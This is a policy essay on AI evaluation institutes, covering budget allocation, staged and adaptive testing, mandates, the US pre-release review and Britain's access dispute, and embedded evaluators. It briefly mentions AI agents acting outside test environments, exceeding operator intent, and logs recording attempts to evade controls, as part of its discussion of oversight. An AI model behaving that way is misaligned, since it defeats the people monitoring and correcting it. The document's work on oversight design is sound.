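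Every interest group may demand a guaranteed minimum. If eight areas were each guaranteed 10% of the budget, only 20% would be left to allocate according to the evidence. A team with guaranteed funding also has less reason to produce useful work, and a very small team may be unable to run a secure laboratory. The guarantees should therefore cover only a few broad areas and expire on a fixed date unless someone has used the team's results.

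With those limits, the most practical rule for an institute seems to be to guarantee each area a minimum and divide the rest by marginal value. The director needs only rough probabilities, and a bad estimate can't leave an area without staff or money. Precaution is more useful for deciding whether to hold back a particular model than for dividing a year's budget.

### Start from the decision

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) took up the Network's open question in July 2026, in a post called *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?* The post covers limits on time, computing power, access and expertise. According to AISI, INESIA advises evaluators to start with the decision their work will inform, including who will make it and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests for signs of a problem, go deeper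 where they find any, and state the limitations in their report.

Suppose a health ministry asks for a test of a chatbot that advises patients whether to see a doctor. If the ministry's contract runs for another two years and has no exit clause, a bad overall score would change very little. The evaluators would do better to look for faults that the supplier has to fix under the contract and save the full test for the renewal.

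INESIA's advice essentially applies the idea of value of information without calculating it. Evaluators who took it too literally would neglect subjects on which no decision is imminent. The British institute's microbiology questions were useful because researchers could compare models from several years, and a ministry with an urgent decision can't go back and commission the earlier measurements. Evaluators also shouldn't cut quality assurance, such as reading transcripts of what a model did, to save money. The Network's members agree that it should continue even when resources are limited.

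Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, approach the problem from the developer's side. Their article in *Science* grew out of workshops held by the EU's AI Office, which has to work out how much testing it can lawfully demand. EU law requires an official measure to be proportionate, and they apply its three parts to tests:

- A suitable test provides useful information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
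- A necessary test has no equally informative alternative with a lower burden. The burden includes money, staff time and interference with the developer's business.
- A balanced test does not cost clearly more than its information is worth, given the risk of the model and the size of the developer.

They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model could help an attacker find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws, and seems to be the most expensive. Each test adds something the others lack, so a regulator might require HonestCyberEval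 first and the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

Mougan and colleagues also argue that the EU's precautionary principle gives considerable weight to continuing to test until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. This means that a proportionate evaluation is not simply the least burdensome one. They don't yet have a way to measure how much information a test provides, which they call an open challenge. An institute could apply their three-part method to its own budget by counting its staff time as the burden. This would help it choose between two hacking tests, but not between a hacking test and a benefits audit, because the method only compares tests of the same risk.

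### Light tests first, deep tests second

Testing in stages can save a lot of effort. Suppose an institute is responsible for 100 systems, five of them dangerous, and a deep test takes 20 units of effort and always finds the danger. Deep tests of all 100 would take 2,000 units. Screening every system at one unit each, then deeply testing the ten that look worst, would take 300.

If a unit cost €10,000, the first plan would cost €20 million and the second €3 million. For comparison, the French computer science institute Inria has €13.5 million in total for its new research programme on evaluating AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026).

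But a screen with 80% sensitivity misses one of the five dangerous systems. The institute finds the first four at an average cost of 75 units each, but would have to spend another 1,700 to find the fifth by testing everything. That expense is reasonable if the missed system could help someone kill thousands of people, but not if it only sometimes gives the wrong opening hours for a library. Any system that could cause severe and irreversible harm should therefore go straight to deep testing.

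Running a second, different screen on the 90 systems that the first screen cleared would cost much less than testing them all deeply. The screen would cost 90 units, and deep tests of the systems it flags would cost about 130 more. If the two screens made unrelated mistakes, together they would miss only 4% of dangerous systems. But their mistakes may be related, for example because both use the same poor prompts, which fail to reveal a model's abilities. Deep tests of five randomly chosen cleared systems would cost 100 units and have about a 6% chance of finding the one dangerous system that the first screen missed, so random checks are mainly useful for measuring the screen's error rate over several years.

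Evaluators can also ration trials within a single test. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) uses 824 recorded trials of an AI agent on 70 airline tasks. Each task has an impact score from 1 (a lookup) to 5 (an irreversible action). Before each trial, a program randomly draws a plausible failure rate for every task, based on the results so far and on features such as whether the task involves a payment. It multiplies that rate by the impact score and runs the task with the highest product. The randomness means that tasks with few results still get tested.

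With only 50 trials, this method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfect choice of trials would have found. Spreading the trials evenly found 25%. A simpler rule, which usually picked the task with the highest impact score multiplied by observed failure rate, found 82%, so a small institute without a statistician would lose little by using it. The advantage over an even spread shrank as the number of trials grew, and with 700 trials an even spread found 81%.

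These methods are meant to find serious failures, and the failure rate among the chosen trials would greatly overstate how often the system fails overall. The system could also fail on tasks that nobody ran. Faulty tasks, like the airline ones that Rabanser and colleagues had to discard, could use up the budget, because a program that looks for failures would keep selecting a task with a wrong answer key.

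### When to move resources and revise the standard

A division of the budget that made sense in January may be wrong by June. Officials should write down in advance what would make them change it, or they will tend to respond to whichever story is in the news. These triggers would cover most cases:

| Trigger | Example of a threshold | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | One death or one agent acting outside its test environment, or twice the usual number of monthly complaints | Investigate at once, and decide within three months whether the standard should have caught it |
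| Capability jump | Novices with AI complete a dangerous laboratory procedure five times as often as novices without it | Deeply test comparable models, and recalculate the division of the budget |
| Saturated test | The best model passes half the tasks, then 90% | Start building a harder test at half, and stop using the old one to compare leading models at 90% |
| Review date | Every six months for test methods, every year for the budget | Renew, change or drop each item |

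The threshold for complaints has to allow for chance. If an agency usually receives ten complaints a month and they arrive independently, it will get 15 or more in a month about once a year, even if the system hasn't changed. It will get 20 or more only about once in 24 years. For severe harm, a single case should be enough to meet the threshold, because more people could be harmed while the agency waits for a pattern.

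The laboratory threshold corresponds to the result that would have raised the forecasters' median to 0.7%. Officials could set it lower for open-weight models. The figures for saturated tests are a matter of judgement, but the first figure has to come early because a good replacement test takes months to build, and a model can go from half marks to nearly full marks in that time.

The institute can't move staff to an urgent risk if it has already committed every post. It could spend perhaps a tenth of its budget on research that can stop at short notice, and reassign those researchers first when an urgent risk appears. Skills are harder to move than money, since a microbiologist can't take over an audit of benefit decisions. Signing contracts with universities and testing firms in advance would shorten the wait for people with the right skills.

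The fixed review dates are meant to catch changes that might otherwise go unreported. A harm may lessen because an agency has repaired its software, or another test may do the same job for half the price, and the team concerned has little reason to point this out. At each review, someone from outside the team should ask what decision the team's last result changed.

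## Should one institute cover every risk, and what powers does it need?

In the budget examples, the institute could audit benefit systems one year and test frontier models the next. None of the main institutes has a mandate that wide. Most concentrate on advanced AI, leave automated decisions to other parts of government, and rely on developers' goodwill for access to new models. It would probably be better for the institute to test frontier models itself, write measurement methods for everyone, and help regulators apply them. It would also need a legal right to access the models it tests.

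### What eight bodies cover

| Body | Automated decision systems | Technical failures | Frontier models | Societal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | No: other programmes handle bias | Partly: safeguards and the conduct of agents | Main focus | Partly: persuasion |
| US: CAISSI | No | Partly: security flaws, including backdoors in foreign systems | Main focus: cyber, biological and chemical risks | Partly: foreign influence through adversaries' systems |
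| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Partly: fairness in systems built on language models | Yes: robustness, security and data quality | Partly: high-risk and unintended uses | Partly: misinformation and manipulation |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute, with IMDA | Partly: bias in language-model applications | Yes: whole applications and agents | Partly: joint tests of agents | Little |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | No: a separate directive covers federal departments | Partly: test methods and reporting | Yes: research and joint tests | Partly: research on synthetic content |
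| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Indirectly: support for the responsible regulators | Partly: tests and technical advice | Yes: joint tests | Partly: monitoring of harms |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | No: a general AI law covers high-impact uses | Yes: for example, data leaks by agents | Yes: research and joint tests | Little |
| EU: AI Office | Mostly left to national authorities | Partly: through rules for general-purpose models | Main focus, with legal powers | Partly: harmful manipulation |

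No body in the table focuses mainly on simple decision systems. Japan's institute has the broadest stated scope. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) lists ten perspectives, including fairness, privacy, explainability and verifiability. But the guide is for systems built on language models, so it would not apply to a program like Robodebt, which used an averaging rule.

The American mandate is narrower. CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations" of threats to national security, according to NIST, and still has its 2025 instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. This list reflects a decision to put national security first, not the strength of the evidence. Auditors have counted hundreds of thousands of wrongful benefit debts, whereas the evidence on AI and biological weapons comes mostly from experiments and forecasts.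 Britain made a similar decision in 2025, when it said that its institute would not focus on bias.

Of the eight bodies, only the EU's AI Office is also a regulator. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and impose fines. The other seven mostly have to ask developers for information and access to their models.

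### The case for a narrow mandate

Few people can test a model's hacking skills or judge a virology protocol. The British institute has "over a hundred" technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. If 30 of them moved to auditing AI used in benefits, housing and policing, frontier testing would lose almost a third of its specialists, and few of the 30 would know the relevant law.

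Legal knowledge matters because the worst faults in decision systems are often legal. A benefits lawyer would have noticed that Australian law counted income by the fortnight, while a machine learning expert would have had no particular reason to. In 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged that Britain was right to regulate AI sector by sector, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

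The two kinds of work also need different rules on secrecy. Frontier testers handle classified intelligence and withhold dangerous details, while people who audit a benefits system should publish almost everything, because claimants need it to challenge decisions. An institute that did both might withhold audit findings out of habit.

### The case for a broad mandate

A narrow mandate works only if capable regulators cover the remaining risks, and often they don't. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that Britain has many regulators tackling some AI harms but no single body to coordinate them, which leaves some victims without redress. The committee also criticised how freely large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It wants a new oversight body for the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new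 AI safety law*.

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a city council all use the same language model, and the model treats people with foreign names less favourably. The health regulator sees only the hospital, the financial regulator sees only the bank, and perhaps nobody examines the council. Each regulator might find a small problem and ask the organisation it oversees to adjust its instructions to the model. Neither regulator can see the whole fault or make the developer fix it.

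Robodebt is also a problem for supporters of a narrow mandate, because knowing the sector was not enough without a sound method. Australia's Ombudsman had jurisdiction over the scheme and experience of government decisions, but still used the wrong test by checking whether the software met its own specification.

The British government has defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, "whether accidental or deliberate", according to Rough (2026) in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. That definition covers both a false debt and a pathogen, so it doesn't settle whether one institute should handle every risk. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that ministers have struggled to agree which risks new rules should address.

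These arguments support broad oversight more strongly than they support a broad institute. In the example of the shared model, the power to order a repair is missing. An institute with no regulatory powers could measure the unfairness for years without correcting it. Parliament could give that power to a regulator and leave the institute to supply the measurements.

### Dividing the work

The choice between a narrow and a broad mandate is easier for one harm at a time, because it depends on what the responsible regulator lacks:

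| Regulator's position | Example | Role for the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Has the powers, knowledge and staff | A medicines regulator with its own statisticians | Share methods, and check that results are comparable |
| Has the powers but can't run the tests | An ombudsman investigating a benefits program | Lend testers, and review the design of the audit |
| Has powers over users but not the developer | A bank regulator that finds a fault in a shared model | Test the model itself, and tell every affected regulator |
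| Doesn't exist | Emotional dependence on a chatbot sold as entertainment | Measure the harm, and report the gap to Parliament |
| Can't see the necessary secrets | Help with biological weapons | Do the testing itself |

Lending staff to regulators is cheaper than building a team in each one. Suppose 12 regulators each need a team of four testers for a quarter of the year, at unrelated times. Separate teams would take 48 people, with no testing to do for most of the year. A shared pool of three teams would match average demand, but requests would exceed it about 35% of the time. With five teams, or 20 people, that would fall to about 5%. The saving would shrink if many regulators needed testers at once, as they would after a fault was found in a widely used model.

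Accredited evaluators, meaning private or nonprofit testers whom a public body has approved, could do routine work such as checking a recruitment tool. The institute would set their methods and retest a random sample of their cases. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one, so developers could instead pay into a common fund and the institute could assign the evaluators.

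Under this arrangement, a regulator that doesn't want to find a problem may never ask the institute for help, a weakness that a single broad institute would not have. The institute should therefore be able to start an inquiry itself and publish a yearly list of harms that no regulator can test for. The list would make these gaps harder for ministers to overlook, though it would not close them.

### The American review process

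A well-designed mandate is of little use if testers can't access the models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The process is voluntary and aimed at the systems with the strongest cyber abilities. Officials have no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The order also promotes the use of AI in cybersecurity and prioritizes enforcing laws against cybercrime (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

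The administration has since finalised the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Many details are confidential, according to Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026). There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but if the process is secret too, outsiders can't tell whether a 30-day review ever led a company to change anything. The government could publish how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how many companies added safeguards as a result, without revealing the questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

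When the White House announced an accord with the AI industry in late September, the vice president stressed working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Ten days later, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The administration may be finding that it cannot learn enough through cooperation alone.

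### How Britain lost early access, and regained it

The American review soon affected Britain. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US officials had tested them. An American official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and was meant to secure US systems before partners received the models (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

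The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British government said the next day that testing before release would continue. These reports are 17 days apart, but the interruption lasted longer. Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to certain American organisations. The reversal allowed companies to share models but did not guarantee that they would.

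Voluntary access had failed before, for a different reason. In 2024, MPs reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the agreement at the Bletchley summit (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). In 2026, the obstacle was a request from a foreign government, which was hard to ignore because that government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national earlier that year.

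Diplomacy restored access in weeks, much faster than Parliament could have passed a law. But Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, said a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The order in which governments test may matter more than the 17 days. Suppose a model is ready for outside testing six weeks before its release. If American officials take their full 30 days first, the British institute has 12 days left, enough for automated tests but not for expert probing or an uplift study. With only 30 days before release, Britain would have no time left. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as they did with the Chinese model Kimi K3.

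A British law requiring access to models would help most when a company is reluctant to give it. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country. That would be less effective if the company's own government had told it not to share the model, because the company might launch later in Britain, or not at all. The law would also have little effect on a model that a developer used only inside its offices in California. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. So Britain needs an agreement with the United States as well as a law.

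### What the Commons committee wants

The committee's report of November 2026 praised AISI but concluded that voluntary cooperation guarantees none of the things that matter most: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Three of its ten gaps concern access, verification and incident reporting. A law to close them would have to settle some practical questions:

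| Gap | Present position in Britain | What a law would have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| No statutory power of access | Companies decide whether and when to share a model | Which models, how many weeks before release, and whether testers can switch safeguards off |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Companies largely assess their own work | Who may verify, what evidence they can demand and who pays |
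| No mandatory incident reporting | Parliament relies heavily on what developers and evaluators disclose | What counts as an incident, the deadline and who receives the report |

The committee also wants a power to restrict or halt deployment. With access alone, AISI could only publish a warning if it found a dangerous ability a week before launch and the company disagreed. But giving the institute itself the power to stop a launch would make it a regulator, and developers might then share less with it informally. Evaluators may also face more pressure to soften a bad result if they know it will automatically block a product. A minister or separate regulator could instead hold the power and be required to respond publicly to the institute's findings.

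Events over the summer strengthened the case for mandatory reports. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament, Narayan described several cases, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. A developer that discovered such an incident and did not report it would not appear in a statement like this.

A reporting deadline of hours is realistic. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A hospital trust attacked by an AI agent could therefore have a legal deadline while the agent's developer had none, even though the developer may be the only one that can tell whether other agents are doing the same thing.

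Access, verification and reporting are part of a wider programme. The committee recommends combining targeted laws with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It argues that each measure has limits on its own. A convention, for example, could apply to developers abroad but would take years to negotiate.

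The government has not committed to the committee's plan. In September, before the report appeared, Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in October Narayan said they would legislate "wherever necessary". On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles that overlap with the committee's proposals on verification and rapid incident reports. They are aims for an international agreement, not a formal reply to the committee. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Governments usually reply to select committees within two months, which would mean by mid-January 2027.

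New powers would also need staff to use them. In an October speech, Narayan recalled that Britain's early laws against child labour in mills achieved little until 1833, when the government created a factory inspectorate. It began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The Budget has provided another £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services, but it is unclear how much of that will pay for testers.

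### Evaluators inside the companies

Burnham told Parliament's Liaison Committee on 30 November that independent experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to a transcript published by Byrne, one of the questioners. Two companies have already begun to do this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of the nonprofit METR had access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

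More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had already signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. It sets five conditions:

- Independence: evaluators keep full editorial control, have no significant other business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Variety: each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
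- Transparency: evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests, such as security or customers' data.
- Protection: the company can't punish unwelcome findings through lawsuits or by cutting off funds.
- Access: evaluators see what senior staff doing similar risk assessments see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

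The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of METR and Transluce, which have since gained such access. All signed in a personal capacity. Their interest in the idea is a reason to check the conditions carefully, but the conditions would restrict evaluators as well as companies.

The announced terms meet some of the conditions better than others:

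| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | One evaluator has deep access, and others have less | Four evaluators |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six METR staff | Limited to the scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Transparency | No veto over METR's reports, but the company can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have more limited rights to publish | Evaluators publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and request delays |

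Outsiders can't easily judge whether the conditions on independence and protection are met, because that depends on contracts and on how a company behaves after a damaging report. The first real test of these conditions will come when an evaluator says a profitable model should not launch.

When Byrne questioned Burnham, he raised Anthropic's redaction of much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had said the material could help other developers move faster. The Forum's letter might well allow this redaction, since it permits redactions for security and public safety. Even a justified redaction can leave the public unable to check the conclusion. A state institute could read the full evidence in confidence and then say publicly whether it supports the published finding.

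Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) names another problem in its title. Access to a company's systems does not by itself establish anything about their safety. Suppose a company lets an evaluator read any of its agents' activity logs, and one log in 10,000 records a serious attempt to evade controls. An evaluator who reads 200 random logs has about a 2% chance of finding such an attempt. For a 95% chance, the evaluator would have to read about 30,000 logs, or search them with software that could miss some attempts. An embedded evaluator therefore needs enough staff and computing power, and the freedom to choose what to examine. The evaluator's report should state how much of the material someone checked.

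Evaluators embedded in a company can watch training and internal use every day, which a small public institute can't do at every company. But a company that invited them in can decline to renew the arrangement. A law could require every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, and the institute could approve the evaluators and compare their methods.

### Capture, cost and political redirection

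An institute that depends on companies for models, information and future jobs may come to see risks as the companies do. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a House of Lords committee report, warned of regulatory capture and called for stronger governance and transparency at the AI Safety Institute. The same worry has come up at another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, unrelated to NIST's programme of that name). Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal from particular decisions.

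Two of CAISI's tasks conflict. It is industry's main point of contact for testing, and it must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A finding that an American model was unusually dangerous would serve the first task and could undermine the second. A legal right of access to models would make an institute less dependent on developers' goodwill, but would not stop staff from moving to the companies they had tested. That needs separate rules, such as a waiting period before a senior evaluator can join a developer and a public record of every meeting and gift.

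Small firms have a different complaint, which is that testing takes a larger share of their revenue. A test that costs £60,000 is 0.001% of annual revenue for a developer that earns £6 billion, but 10% for a company that earns £600,000. Heavy testing could therefore entrench the largest developers. Exempting small firms would be a mistake, because ten people can run an app that advises a million patients. It would be better to base the duty to test on what the system can do and how many people it affects, and to give small firms free test software and a subsidy. Most of them build on someone else's model, so they could reuse the developer's test results and pay only to test what they had added.

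Political redirection is harder to prevent, because an elected government is entitled to set priorities. Britain's institute dropped bias from its work in 2025, and a minister needed only to announce the change. Parliament could write the institute's broad areas of work into law, so that a minister would need a vote to abandon one. The law should not list particular tests, since a test can be out of date within months. Ministers could still move money between areas by written direction, but they would have to publish the direction and their reasons. They should not be able to change a result or delay its publication, except to remove details that would help an attacker.
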